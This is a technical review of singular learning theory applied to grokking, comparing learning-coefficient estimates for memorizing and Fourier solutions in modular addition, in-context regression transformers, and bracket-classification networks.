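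A solution with fewer than 344 active units exists. The hand-built Fourier circuit needs eight units per frequency, so a network can use all 26 frequencies with 208 units. The 26 waves add up to a single spike at the right answer plus a constant. The loss that Cullen and colleagues use subtracts each output's average over the examples, which removes the constant and makes the fit exact. For 208 active units, the formula gives 16,432, well below 27,136.

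But the formula leaves out what the other 816 units add to λ. A silent unit's incoming weights can change freely as long as its outgoing weights stay at zero, but moving the outgoing weights away from zero adds an unwanted term to the outputs. In the simplest example, a single spare unit contributes v · w² where the target is 0, so its loss is v²w⁴. At v = 0 and w = 1, the loss rises as v², and the unit adds 1/2 to λ. Even at v = 0 and w = 0, it adds 1/4.

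In the full network, a silent unit with random incoming weights can add up to p directions, which raises λ by up to 26.5. If none of these directions overlap with others, 343 active and 681 silent units give a λ of about 45,100 instead of 27,097. Every unit then adds at least p/2, so the total can't fall below pK/2. A small effective width is therefore not enough to give the Fourier solution a lower λ than the frozen memorizing one. The silent units would also need incoming weights that are zero or that repeat what other units already compute.

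### Final estimates against p and K

Cullen and colleagues tested the late formula by training networks with different p and K and estimating the LLC at the end of each run. The final estimate grew linearly with p at each width K, and linearly with K at each p. They plot these lines but don't state their slopes or how closely the points fit. They kept the sampler settings fixed and compared only the scaling, treating the absolute values as correct up to an unknown factor.

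The formula predicts that λ grows linearly in both p and K, but one would predict the same without singular learning theory. In a regular model, λ is half the number of weights, which is 3pK/2 here and differs from the formula's K(3p − 1)/2 by less than 1% at p = 53. Because the scale factor is unknown, no fit could tell the two apart. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that the network is degenerate in the way the theory describes, or to any notable degree.

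The coefficient's growth with K also weighs against a small effective width. Networks of every width tested eventually generalized, and if each had ended with the same small circuit plus idle units, the formula with K_eff would give them all the same coefficient. Cullen and colleagues conclude that wider models are not simply "the small model plus redundant neurons". *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* notes that Gromov's explicit weights work in the limit of infinite width. This gives the conclusion some independent support, because it means a wider network has a use for its extra units.

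Still, the measurement can't establish it. The sampler adds noise to every weight, including the outgoing weights of idle units, and this raises the loss. The estimate could therefore also grow linearly with K if the circuit stayed fixed and only the number of idle units increased, though the line would have a shallower slope and wouldn't pass through zero. One could check for idle units by measuring the outgoing weights in the trained networks, or by deleting the units with the smallest ones and testing whether the network still works.

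In the hackathon experiment, by contrast, the estimates rose only slightly when Panickssery and Vaintrob used networks with over three times as many weights. They used different sampler settings, and their networks had an embedding layer, a different activation function and probably a different loss, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But anyone who relies on the hackathon result has to explain why the estimates grew in proportion to network size in the other study.

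### Counting the output equations

Simple counting shows that the late formula can't hold for the baseline network. The argument here is independent arithmetic, not a result of Cullen and colleagues.

The late value of 80,896 is 99.4% of half the number of weights, so the formula implies that almost nothing about this network is degenerate, although it has far more weights than the task needs. The value is too high if λ is half the number of independent weight directions that change the outputs. The loss depends on the weights only through the p outputs for each of the p² pairs, or 148,877 outputs in total. At most 148,877 independent directions can change them, so half the count is at most about 74,400. The formula requires 161,792 independent directions. Its non-degeneracy assumption, that the directions of different units don't overlap, must therefore fail at this size, even if the loss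 covers the whole table.

The excess arises because the derivation assumes that any change to the matrices behind the outputs changes the loss, which is false for modular addition. Each input contains exactly one a and one b, so a matrix entry that multiplies two different values of a has no effect. At p = 53, each matrix has 5,671 free entries, but the output depends on only 2,809 combinations of them, one for each pair (a, b).

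Cullen and colleagues check this in a smaller example, a network with four inputs, two hidden units, one output and biases. It has 13 weights and ten directions that change the function, so λ is 5. Their inputs lie on a sphere, where the squares of the coordinates sum to 1, so a certain change to the matrix can cancel a change to the bias. They show that none of the ten directions produces this cancellation. The corresponding check fails for one-hot pairs. Even a single unit loses a direction, because adding a number to all its weights for a and subtracting it from all its weights for b leaves w·x unchanged. Each unit then has 3p − 2 directions instead of 3p − 1, which slightly lowers the late value, to 80,384.

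On the training loss, the limit is much tighter. With N training pairs there are only pN outputs to fit, and fitting them exactly means satisfying pN equations. Suppose these equations are independent at some solution, so that each output can be nudged by itself through a suitable small change in the weights. The loss then rises quadratically in exactly pN directions and is flat in all the others, and

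λ = pN/2

For 1,124 training pairs this is 29,786. Subtracting each output's average removes one equation per output, which lowers the figure by 26.5. The paper's theorem for linearized networks, which approximate a network's output as a linear function of its weights, has the same form. There λ is half the rank of a matrix, and that rank can't exceed the number of outputs to fit.

Any exact solution with independent equations has a coefficient of about 29,800, whether it memorizes or generalizes, because the argument does not depend on the network's outputs for unseen pairs. The large gap between 27,136 and 80,896 therefore disappears. Unfreezing the incoming weights at an exact memorizing solution can increase the number of independent directions up to the same limit but cannot reduce it. The late formula can hold for at most 377 active units on this training set, because more units would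 require more independent directions than there are equations.

If training always uses 40% of the pairs, the count pN/2 equals 0.2p³, which doesn't depend on K, whereas the measured values grew linearly with both p and K. These results don't conflict for narrow networks, with K below about 0.13p² (widths up to 377 at p = 53), because the units supply fewer directions than there are equations. At the baseline width of 1,024, continued growth with K would mean either that the equations are dependent to an extent that varies with K, or that the estimate reflects something other than λ. The sampler could easily produce such growth, since a wider network has more weights for it to disturb.

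### Why the Fourier solution is a special point

If the Fourier solution has the lower coefficient, its output equations must be dependent. The general formulas do not cover this case. Cullen and colleagues state that the formulas need non-degeneracy conditions, and they describe the condition that the directions of different units never cancel as "generic but not automatic". Generic means that it holds except on a set of weights with zero volume. The revised version of the paper requires a generic point and hidden units in general position. It also excludes what algebraic geometers call defective cases, in which a sum of K terms has fewer free directions than expected. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the rank and the coefficient both drop where the conditions fail.

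Randomly chosen weights almost certainly meet such conditions, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Singular learning theory focuses on the exceptional points, around which the low-loss volume is unusually large. Weights made of a few exact waves are very far from generic.

The hand-built circuit violates the theorem's condition that the matrices wwᵀ be linearly independent. For one frequency, its eight units compute the squares of cos A ± cos B, sin A ± sin B, sin A ± cos B and cos A ± sin B. The first four squares add up to 4 on every pair, because cos² + sin² = 1, and so do the last four. Adding any number to an output's weights from the first four units and subtracting it from its weights from the last four therefore leaves the output unchanged. The theorem thus does not support even the figure of 16,432 for 208 active units.

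A similar count works when every hidden unit's weights are pure waves, with its incoming and outgoing weights sharing one frequency. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both of frequency k, gives a combination of nine functions: a constant, cos 2A, sin 2A, cos 2B, sin 2B and the four products of cos A or sin A with cos B or sin B. All frequencies share the constant, so at p = 53 the 26 frequencies provide 1 + 26 · 8 = 209 functions. rank(F) is therefore at most 209 for a network of any width, whereas random incoming weights would give 1,024.

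Changes to the outgoing weights therefore supply at most 209 · 53 = 11,077 directions, compared with 54,272 for random features. Changes to the incoming weights add more, but with two restrictions. They multiply the unit's own wave by a function of a plus a function of b, and they reach the outputs only through waves of the unit's frequency. Counting all the changes of both kinds, and counting those that coincide only once, gives an upper limit of

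8p² − 19p + 12

directions, which is 21,477 at p = 53. That is barely a third of the 59,572 equations for the training set. The limit doesn't depend on K, and once p is above about 20 it is smaller than the number of equations when training uses 40% of the pairs.

| Kind of solution, p = 53, K = 1,024, N = 1,124 | Directions that change the outputs, to first order | Half that number |
|---|---|---|
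| Frozen random incoming weights | 54,272 | 27,136 |
| Exact fit with independent equations | 59,572 | 29,786 |
| Pure Fourier waves in every unit | at most 21,477 | at most 10,738.5 |

This supports the order that Cullen and colleagues propose better than their effective-width argument does, because it doesn't require most of the network to be idle. The degeneracy arises because many units compute combinations of the same few functions, so most small changes to the weights either cancel or duplicate one another.

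When the equations are dependent, half the number of first-order directions is only a lower limit on λ, because a direction with no first-order effect may still raise the loss through higher-order terms. The toy loss w⁴, for instance, is the squared error of an output w² whose target is 0. At w = 0 the output has zero slope, so there are no first-order directions, but λ is 1/4. Finding the exact coefficient of the Fourier solution would therefore require working out how the loss rises in tens of thousands of such directions.

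The result is also hard to apply to trained networks because their waves are not quite pure, as Gromov found, and a small irregularity is enough to break an exact dependence between equations. If a trained network fits its training pairs exactly and its equations are all independent, even if only weakly, its exact coefficient is about 29,800, the same as for a memorizing solution.

The two solutions would then differ in how steeply the loss rises along each direction. Near an almost pure Fourier solution, tens of thousands of directions would have very small curvature, and a sampler with finite precision could not distinguish most of them from flat ones. At the settings Cullen and colleagues used, γ = 5 and nβ = 30, the localization term alone suppresses most of a direction's contribution to the estimate if the loss rises along it as a · w² with a well below 0.08. The estimated LLC could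 therefore be lower for the Fourier solution even if the exact coefficients were equal, depending on how pure the waves are and on the sampler's precision.

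## Dataset size and the timing of grokking

The learning coefficient of a memorizing solution depends on how many pairs it has to fit, so enlarging the training set can change which solution has the lower free energy. In grokking, however, the training set stays the same, and the network moves from the memorizing solution to the algorithmic one as training continues. A theory can therefore correctly identify which solution a dataset favours without predicting when, or whether, training reaches it.

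### More examples and more training steps

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, separate the two kinds of change. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior's preferred region changes as the number of examples n grows. In a dynamical transition, a network changes abruptly during training. They studied both in a tiny network that squeezes six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weight vectors tend to form regular polygons. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon therefore has the lower free energy once

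0.02055 · n > 1.5 · log n

which happens at about n = 445 if one takes these losses as they stand and ignores constant terms. With fewer examples, the posterior prefers the pentagon despite its higher loss.

Training also moved from high loss and low λ to low loss and high λ. Each time the loss dropped suddenly, the estimated learning coefficient λ jumped. Chen and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one, and call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

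Grokking doesn't fit this pattern, because the training loss is close to zero both before and after the transition, and λ is supposed to fall. At equal loss, the free energies of the memorizing and general solutions differ by (λ_mem − λ_gen) · log n. If both coefficients are fixed, adding examples widens this gap but never reverses it. Which solution is preferred can only change if a coefficient depends on the dataset, as it can when it is computed from the training loss.

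### Where the coefficients meet

In the frozen-weight formula of Cullen and colleagues, each additional training pair adds p/2 to the memorizing coefficient until there are as many pairs as hidden units. When all the weights are free, an exact fit to N pairs with independent equations has a coefficient of pN/2, which grows at the same rate as long as the network has enough weights. The limit for a pure Fourier solution, 8p² − 19p + 12 directions, does not depend on N. This limit equals pN at about 405 pairs for p = 53 and 885 for p = 113.

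The memorizing solution doesn't necessarily have a lower learning coefficient than the Fourier solution below that size. The Fourier solution also has only pN outputs on the training set, so at most pN independent directions in parameter space can change them to first order.

| Training pairs (p = 53) | Directions for an exact fit with independent equations | Upper limit for a pure Fourier solution |
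|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| 405 | 21,465 | 21,465 |
| 800 | 42,400 | 21,477 |
| 1,124 | 59,572 | 21,477 |

For small training sets, this count gives the Fourier solution no advantage, and the two coefficients may be equal. The constant terms in the free energy would then determine which solution the posterior favours. Pure waves are a tiny subset of the weights that fit 100 pairs, so the posterior would presumably favour solutions that get the unseen pairs wrong. There would still be a critical dataset size, but the coefficients would be equal below it and differ above it, instead of crossing. None of the studies covered here has tested this directly by estimating both coefficients at a fixed p while varying N.

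### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, had already predicted a critical dataset size from the weight norm. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits (the scores for the candidate answers) from small weights. A memorizing circuit must store each new example, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows, while the general circuit's efficiency should stay constant because it already gets new examples right. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, which would be the memorizing one below the critical size and the general one above it.

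They tested these predictions on one-layer transformers with p = 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to reach the same logit, while networks that used the Fourier solution did not. Results varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on a small subset of those pairs. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and hardly changed with the strength of weight decay. Networks that kept a test accuracy of about 70% had between 800 and 1,000 pairs in their subsets.

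Near the critical size, a network might also settle on a mixture of both circuits. Varma and colleagues looked for this by training 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with clear partial generalization, or semi-grokking. Others generalized partially only for a while. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

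The ungrokking threshold is close to the dataset size at which the two learning coefficients should be equal. That size is 885 pairs by the count above and 904 by the hackathon's fitted laws, which are 8p for addition and one per entry for a random table. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Varma and colleagues tested sizes about 25% apart on a different architecture, and the hackathon's factor of 8 depends on the sampler settings. Repeating the ungrokking experiment at several values of p would show whether the threshold grows in proportion to p.

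Two details of the experiment favour the norm explanation over one based on volume. Each update used the whole training set, so no sampling noise could push the networks towards regions of larger volume. The threshold also did not move when weight decay changed. If volume and norm had both mattered, weakening weight decay should have given volume more influence and moved the threshold, unless the thresholds set by volume and by norm happen to fall at the same dataset size.

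### The same data can lead to different solutions

A single critical size cannot describe all of these results. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, while previously grokked networks kept that accuracy with fewer than half as many. Varma and colleagues conclude that their critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because initialization and training affect which circuits a network finds. They also found that, in the ungrokking range, networks starting from the general solution always reached a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, which had therefore stopped at worse solutions.

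Physicists would call this hysteresis, in which a system stays in its old state after another has become preferable. Hysteresis is typical of first-order phase transitions, such as the freezing of water. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derive such a transition for two tasks, modular addition with squared activations and learning a cubic polynomial. They study noisy training that has reached equilibrium, so their results describe the Bayesian posterior and do not involve training time. Changing the sample size, the noise or the network's width can cause the transition. In the polynomial task, doubling the number of examples has the same effect as cutting the width to a quarter. Just past the transition, some hidden units have learned the useful feature and others have not, much as droplets and vapour coexist. The calculation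 does not use λ, and it averages over the data in a way that removes the gap between training and test performance. It explains an abrupt change in what the units learn, but not the long delay.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, asks how much data a network needs for the Fourier features to exist as stable targets of training. He shows that early in feature learning, each hidden unit climbs an energy function that depends on the training data. With the full addition table, the peaks of this function are single-frequency waves. A random sample on the order of p log p pairs is enough to preserve these peaks with high probability. The required fraction of the table therefore shrinks roughly as (log p)/p, and his experiments, averaged over 20 seeds, follow that curve closely.

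Tian's condition concerns whether the general features are available, while the free energy concerns which solution is preferable. Even when there are peaks for both generalizing and non-generalizing features, the optimizer can determine which one a network reaches. With p = 127 and 20% of the table, Tian's networks learned Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but learned non-generalizing features with a higher energy at 0.005. Every network had the same amount of data, so dataset size alone could not have predicted which solution it reached.

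### When general learning comes first

More data can also remove the delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* explains the timing by comparing how fast a transformer generalizes with how fast it memorizes. It measures how many epochs the model needs to generalize on modular division and how many it needs to fit random labels with the same information content. Small models fit random labels slowly, so they can generalize before they would have had time to memorize, and show no grokking even when they have room to store the whole training set.

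Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at which these two times are equal was an excellent guide to where consistent grokking began (the rank correlation was 0.988), although grokking began at models about 32% smaller than predicted. The fitted laws are

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 · exp(15.5 f)

where P is the number of weights and f is the share of the model's estimated storage capacity that the data would fill. At p = 113, with half the table for training, they give the following times.

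| Weights | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 212 | 124 | no delay |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 | grokking |

As p grows, the training set grows and the range of model sizes that grok narrows. The laws predict that this range disappears at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. The boundary is only approximate, since there were five cases of consistent grokking at p = 173, 181 and 191, but no model size tested at p = 193, 197 or 199 grokked in all ten seeds.

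These predictions don't use learning coefficients. They also don't explain what causes the two speeds, since the laws are curve fits and the theoretical models offered for them don't fully reproduce how generalization time scales. But they show that grokking can disappear because generalization has become relatively fast, while the preferable solution stays the same.

### The Arrhenius hypothesis

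*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tries to connect the delay to free energy directly. It borrows from the law that Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889 for the speed of chemical reactions. If a network has only memorized at step i and has grokked by step j, the hypothesis is

j − i ∝ exp(β_eff · ΔF), with ΔF = F_i − F_j

where β_eff is an effective inverse temperature that depends on training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The stated intuition is that the waiting time depends exponentially on how far the free energy drops.

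The main test used the 168 of 500 runs that grokked. A line fitted to the logarithm of the waiting time against ΔF had a negative slope but a low R², so it explained little of the variation. The paper calls this consistent with the hypothesis. However, the slope in the printed formula is β_eff, which should be positive if it is an inverse temperature, so a negative slope contradicts the formula however the drop is defined. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of ΔF, so the result doesn't clearly establish whether larger drops went with shorter or longer waits.

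Another difficulty is that some of the 332 excluded networks might have grokked later, so excluding them removes the longest waiting times. An analysis that kept them as long waits of unknown length would be more reliable. ΔF also depends on training loss, not only on the learning coefficient λ. With 1,124 training pairs, a difference of 0.01 in average training loss changes the free energy as much as a difference of 1.6 in λ. A correlation with ΔF could therefore partly reflect how far the training loss had fallen by the checkpoint labelled as memorizing.

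The second test used 60 toy networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied, each trained for 4,500 steps. The paper counted any segment of the smoothed loss curve that contributed at least 10% of the total fall as a transition. This time the fitted line sloped upwards, but a cruder detection method without smoothing gave a downward slope. The transition times also formed three clusters. The paper suggests that the detection method caused the clusters, or that such small networks change at fairly fixed times, and it calls the experiment inconclusive. Chen and colleagues found that λ rises at these transitions while the loss falls, so even a clear result might not have applied to grokking.

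### Does the coefficient follow problem difficulty?

A value of ΔF is only as reliable as the estimates of λ used to calculate it. The same paper used three kinds of model to examine how these estimates change as a problem gets harder.

| Model | Measure of difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials fitted to 500 points | degree, from 1 to 1,000 | below the expected value of half the degree, and lower for narrower input ranges |
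| Linear networks with 100 inputs and outputs | rank r of the network, from 1 to 100 | −0.429r² + 87.3r, close to the theoretical −0.5r² + 100r |
| Autoencoders with ReLU units | number of dimensions in the data, up to 100 | linear growth, with R² = 0.998 |

The linear networks are the best check because their theoretical coefficient is known. The estimates have the right shape, but both terms of the fit are about 13 or 14% too small.

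The paper attributes the low learning coefficient estimates for polynomials to the restricted input range, on which it says different polynomial coefficients could give the same function. But two different polynomials can't be equal on a whole interval. Above degree 499, they can be equal at all 500 training points, which does lower the learning coefficient for the training loss. At lower degrees, the sampler is a more likely cause. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001, so changing its coefficient barely affects the loss, and the sampler treats that direction as flat.

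A footnote mentions an unpublished comparison on a sine-wave regression task. A wide ReLU network, chosen to represent memorization, had a lower estimated learning coefficient than a linear model built from Fourier waves, chosen to represent generalization. The result shows that estimates can rise smoothly with difficulty within one family of models and still fail to rank different families by how well they generalize. It doesn't rank two solutions of one network, because the two models have different architectures.

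### End states and barriers

Under the chemical law, the rate of a reaction is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature, k is a constant and E is the height of the barrier between the starting materials and the products. The drop in free energy from starting materials to products determines which predominates at equilibrium, not how fast the reaction goes. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but the barrier is so high that diamonds don't noticeably turn into graphite.

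If a network had to cross a free-energy barrier to grok, the waiting time would depend on the height of the barrier rather than on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. Suppose the memorizing solution has a free energy of 100 and the general solution has a free energy of 20. If the waiting time is proportional to exp(barrier height), a barrier of 30 means a wait about 70 billion times as long as a barrier of 5, even though the free energy drops by 80 in both cases. Lowering the learning coefficient λ of the general solution makes that solution more favourable without necessarily changing the barrier.

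Chemists find that larger drops often go with lower barriers among closely related reactions. Repeated runs of one network might behave similarly, which would explain a correlation between the drop and the delay. The effect of dataset size is loosely consistent with this, since removing training pairs reduces any advantage of the general solution and networks then take longer to grok. But Varma and colleagues note that the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, which they list as an unsolved puzzle. If the drop shrank roughly in proportion to the number of pairs removed, a delay that depended exponentially on the drop would grow only roughly exponentially.

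Grokking also probably does not involve waiting at a barrier. Nanda and colleagues saw the Fourier circuit grow throughout the long plateau in their transformer, which looks more like slow progress than a sudden escape. Tian's theory gives a mechanism for this progress. Once the output weights have fitted the training data, the useful gradient reaching the hidden layer is proportional to weight decay, as long as weight decay is small. If the hidden weights have to move a fixed distance, halving the weight decay would roughly double the delay. In his experiments with p = 71, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

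The distribution of waiting times could help distinguish slow progress from escape over a barrier. Random escape at a constant rate gives widely scattered times. About a tenth of identical runs would finish in less than 11% of the average wait, and another tenth would take more than 2.3 times the average. Steady progress would usually give a narrower spread. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) derives the exact distribution of grokking times for two simple models, so such predictions are possible without treating the delay as a chemical reaction.

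A direct Arrhenius test would vary the temperature. In network training, using a smaller batch at the same learning rate adds noise, which roughly corresponds to raising the temperature. If escape over a barrier sets the delay, the logarithm of the delay should rise linearly with the inverse of the noise level, and the slope would give the barrier height. The delay should also become practically infinite as the noise disappears. Varma and colleagues' transformers grokked with full-batch training, mostly without the instabilities that adaptive optimizers can cause, which is evidence against that last prediction.

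## Memorizing and general solutions outside modular arithmetic

None of the modular addition experiments estimates the LLC at two finished solutions of the same training set. Studies of two other tasks come closer to doing this. In one, transformers learn regression from examples, and the memorizing solution has the lower loss. In the other, transformers classify strings of brackets, and two rules fit the training data equally well.

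### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the linear regression problem on which Hoogland's group had earlier seen the LLC fall while the weight norm rose. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y). Every x is a random list of eight numbers, and y is t · x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The list t, called a task, also has eight numbers and stays the same throughout a sequence. The network isn't given t and has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The experimenters draw M tasks from a normal distribution before training and build every training sequence from one of them.

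The general solution is ridge regression, which ignores the list of tasks. It estimates t from the earlier pairs by least squares, and shrinks the estimate towards zero to allow for noise:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds the earlier inputs, one per row, Y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. This method is the best possible if every sequence has a new task drawn from the normal distribution.

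The memorizing solution stores the M tasks. It gives each stored task t_m a weight according to how well it fits the earlier pairs,

exp(−Σ(y − t_m · x)² / 2σ²)

and uses the weighted average of the stored tasks as its estimate. It still has to work out which task a sequence comes from, so it memorizes tasks and not individual examples, unlike a lookup table for modular addition.

For example, suppose each task is a single number t and the network is given one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.8. Ridge regression estimates t as 0.8/1.125, or 0.71. If the stored tasks are 1 and −1, the memorizing solution weights 1 over −1 by about 360,000 to 1 and estimates 1.00. If the sequence comes from a stored task, the memorizing solution is almost exactly right and ridge regression is off by 0.29. If it comes from a new task with t = 0.8, ridge regression is off by 0.09 and the memorizing solution by 0.20.

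Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps without weight decay, using 1,024 fresh sequences per step. They varied the number of tasks from 1 to 32,768 across networks, and trained one more on a new task for every sequence.

| Tasks M | Course of training | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | directly to memorizing | memorizing |
| 6 and 8 | slight detour towards ridge regression | memorizing |
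| 16 to 128 | close to ridge regression first, then memorizing | memorizing |
| 182 and 256 | close to ridge regression first, then partly away from it | in between |
| 362 and above | directly to ridge regression | ridge regression |

In the middle range, the networks first become good at new tasks and then get worse, the reverse of grokking. The loss on new tasks was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128.

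### The trade between loss and complexity

The researchers estimated the LLC of each network at the end of training. Networks trained on short lists supplied the values for the memorizing solution, and the network that always got new tasks supplied the value for ridge regression. On very short lists, the memorizing solution had the lower estimate. Its estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at around the list length where the detour begins. Above 32 tasks it stopped rising. (Carroll and colleagues plot these estimates but don't list the values.)

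They explain the detour with the free energy, n times the loss plus λ log n. The memorizing solution always has the lower loss on its own list, although the advantage shrinks as the list grows. On a very short list it has the lower λ as well, so nothing favours ridge regression. On a longer list it has the higher λ. The posterior then prefers ridge regression at first and switches to the memorizing solution once

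n · (difference in loss) > (difference in λ) · log n

Suppose the memorizing solution's loss is lower by 0.001 and its λ is higher by 50. The switch to memorizing then comes at about 671,000 sequences, or 655 steps of this training procedure. If the loss advantage is halved, it comes at about 1.42 million sequences. Longer lists reduce the loss advantage and, at least up to 32 tasks, raise the estimated λ. Both changes should delay the switch, and it did come later with longer lists.

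This explanation requires the solutions to have different losses, so it doesn't apply to grokking, where the losses are nearly equal. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off doesn't explain transitions that reduce complexity, and suggest that the smaller terms in the free energy might. The regression networks train on new sequences at every step, so training time is a more natural stand-in for n than it is with a fixed training set. But here too, it is unproven that results about the posterior apply to gradient descent.

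If the hackathon's fitted laws for modular addition are extended to very small tables, they likewise give the general solution the lower learning coefficient only when there are enough examples to memorize.

The regression estimates warrant caution because the study doesn't compare two minima of one loss function. The estimate for ridge regression comes from a network trained on different data from the memorizing networks. On a finite list of tasks, ridge regression may not even be a minimum, because memorizing the tasks would lower the loss.

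The sampling runs for the memorizing networks had also not fully settled at the end of training on short lists. If the loss was still climbing, these estimates are too low, and the true crossing comes at a shorter list. The localization strength γ was only 0.01, so the localization term cancelled at most about 0.1% of the sampler's movement over a run of 4,000 steps. A weight with no effect on the loss would move by about 0.45 in that time. How far the sampler moved therefore depended on the length of the run rather than on γ, and differences in weight size could have affected the comparison.

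LLC estimates during training give only partial support. For some of the shorter lists in the middle range, the LLC jumped at about the time the network left ridge regression, as the trade-off predicts. For longer lists the jump was weak or absent, but a general decline in the LLC at the same time may have hidden it. This decline also occurred in networks that never left ridge regression.

The theory also implies that the memorizing solution should eventually replace ridge regression for any finite list of tasks, since even a small advantage in loss is decisive when n is large enough. With 362 or more tasks, this never happened. Carroll and colleagues consider limited network capacity, too little training and a loss of the network's ability to change as explanations, but don't settle on one. Too little training is plausible, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft,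 Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that networks estimating the mix of balls in an urn, a related problem, moved slowly towards memorizing even with very many tasks.

### The same trade-off without the LLC

Wurgaft and colleagues also explain the regression detour by a trade between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity by file size. They write each method as code together with any data it needs, run several lossless compression programs on the result, and take the smallest output as its size K. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

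c · N^(1−α) · (difference in loss) − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

where K_mem and K_gen are the sizes of the memorizing and general methods. They fit only c, α and β to the networks' behaviour. A mixture of the two methods, weighted by these odds, then matched the networks' predictions on regression with a mean R² of 0.97.

This account of the behaviour is much more exact than Carroll and colleagues' and doesn't use the LLC. The detour is therefore evidence for some tradeoff between loss and complexity, but it can't show that the LLC is the right measure of complexity. File size doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, because the exponent β is fitted and gets smaller in wider networks. Wurgaft and colleagues call their link between file size and the complexity of implementing a method in a transformer too simple, and suggest improving it with measures that depend on the architecture,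 such as the LLC.

Program length and the estimated LLC follow the same broad pattern. For one task, a program can store eight numbers and multiply, which takes less code than ridge regression. For M tasks, it has to store 8M numbers, while the ridge regression program stays the same length. When M is large enough, the memorizing program is longer than the ridge regression one, and its estimated LLC is also higher.

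Increasing the number of tasks from 32 to 128 raises the number of values to store from 256 to 1,024, but the estimated LLC stayed level. Carroll and colleagues suspect that their trained networks only approximate the memorizing solution. If so, the networks may not store the whole list accurately, and their LLC shouldn't be compared with the length of the ideal program. The sampler could also have missed some of the added complexity.

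### Two rules for brackets

The bracket task allows a more direct comparison, because networks with the same architecture and training data end at different solutions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 opening and closing brackets. Two rules fit their training data:

- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
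- Nested accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Both rules accept `(()())` and reject `(()(`. They disagree on `())(`, which has equal counts but closes a bracket too early. The researchers left all such strings out of the training set and used them as a test. A network has learned Nested if it rejects them and Equal-Count if it accepts them.

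All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kind they had trained on. On the test strings, most networks followed one of the two rules, but a few one-layer networks trained without weight decay relied on the first bracket instead. As in modular addition, the training loss can't distinguish the solutions, and only performance on examples left out of training shows which one a network learned. However, neither main rule is a lookup table, so the experiment doesn't compare memorizing with generalizing.

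In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated the LLC of 15 of these networks, all with three layers, four attention heads per layer and the same weight decay. The networks' accuracies on the test strings varied widely. Wang and Murfet made the estimates at the end of training, on the same data and with the same sampler settings, a comparison missing from the modular addition studies. However, they show the values only in a plot and do not state in the text which rule has the lower LLC on the original data. They focus on how the estimates change when the data change.

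### Changing the data to change the rule

Wang and Murfet wanted to find training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They sampled weights around a trained network and computed what they call the susceptibility of each example:

χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w))

Here L is the average loss, ℓ is the loss on the one example, and Cov is their covariance over the sampled weights. A high χ is supposed to mean that giving the example more weight raises the LLC. They computed χ for 1,024 training strings in 30 networks and compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count.

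Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and, counting from left to right, closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening brackets are, as in `)))(()`. Both rules reject both kinds. Wang and Murfet made two new datasets, one for each kind, by replacing many of the original rejected strings with strings of that kind. They estimated the LLC of the 15 existing networks on each dataset, and then trained 100 new networks on each.

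| Training data | LLC of Nested networks | LLC of Equal-Count networks | Mean accuracy of new networks by the Nested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | much higher | nearly unchanged | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | much lower | lower, but by less | 0.497 |

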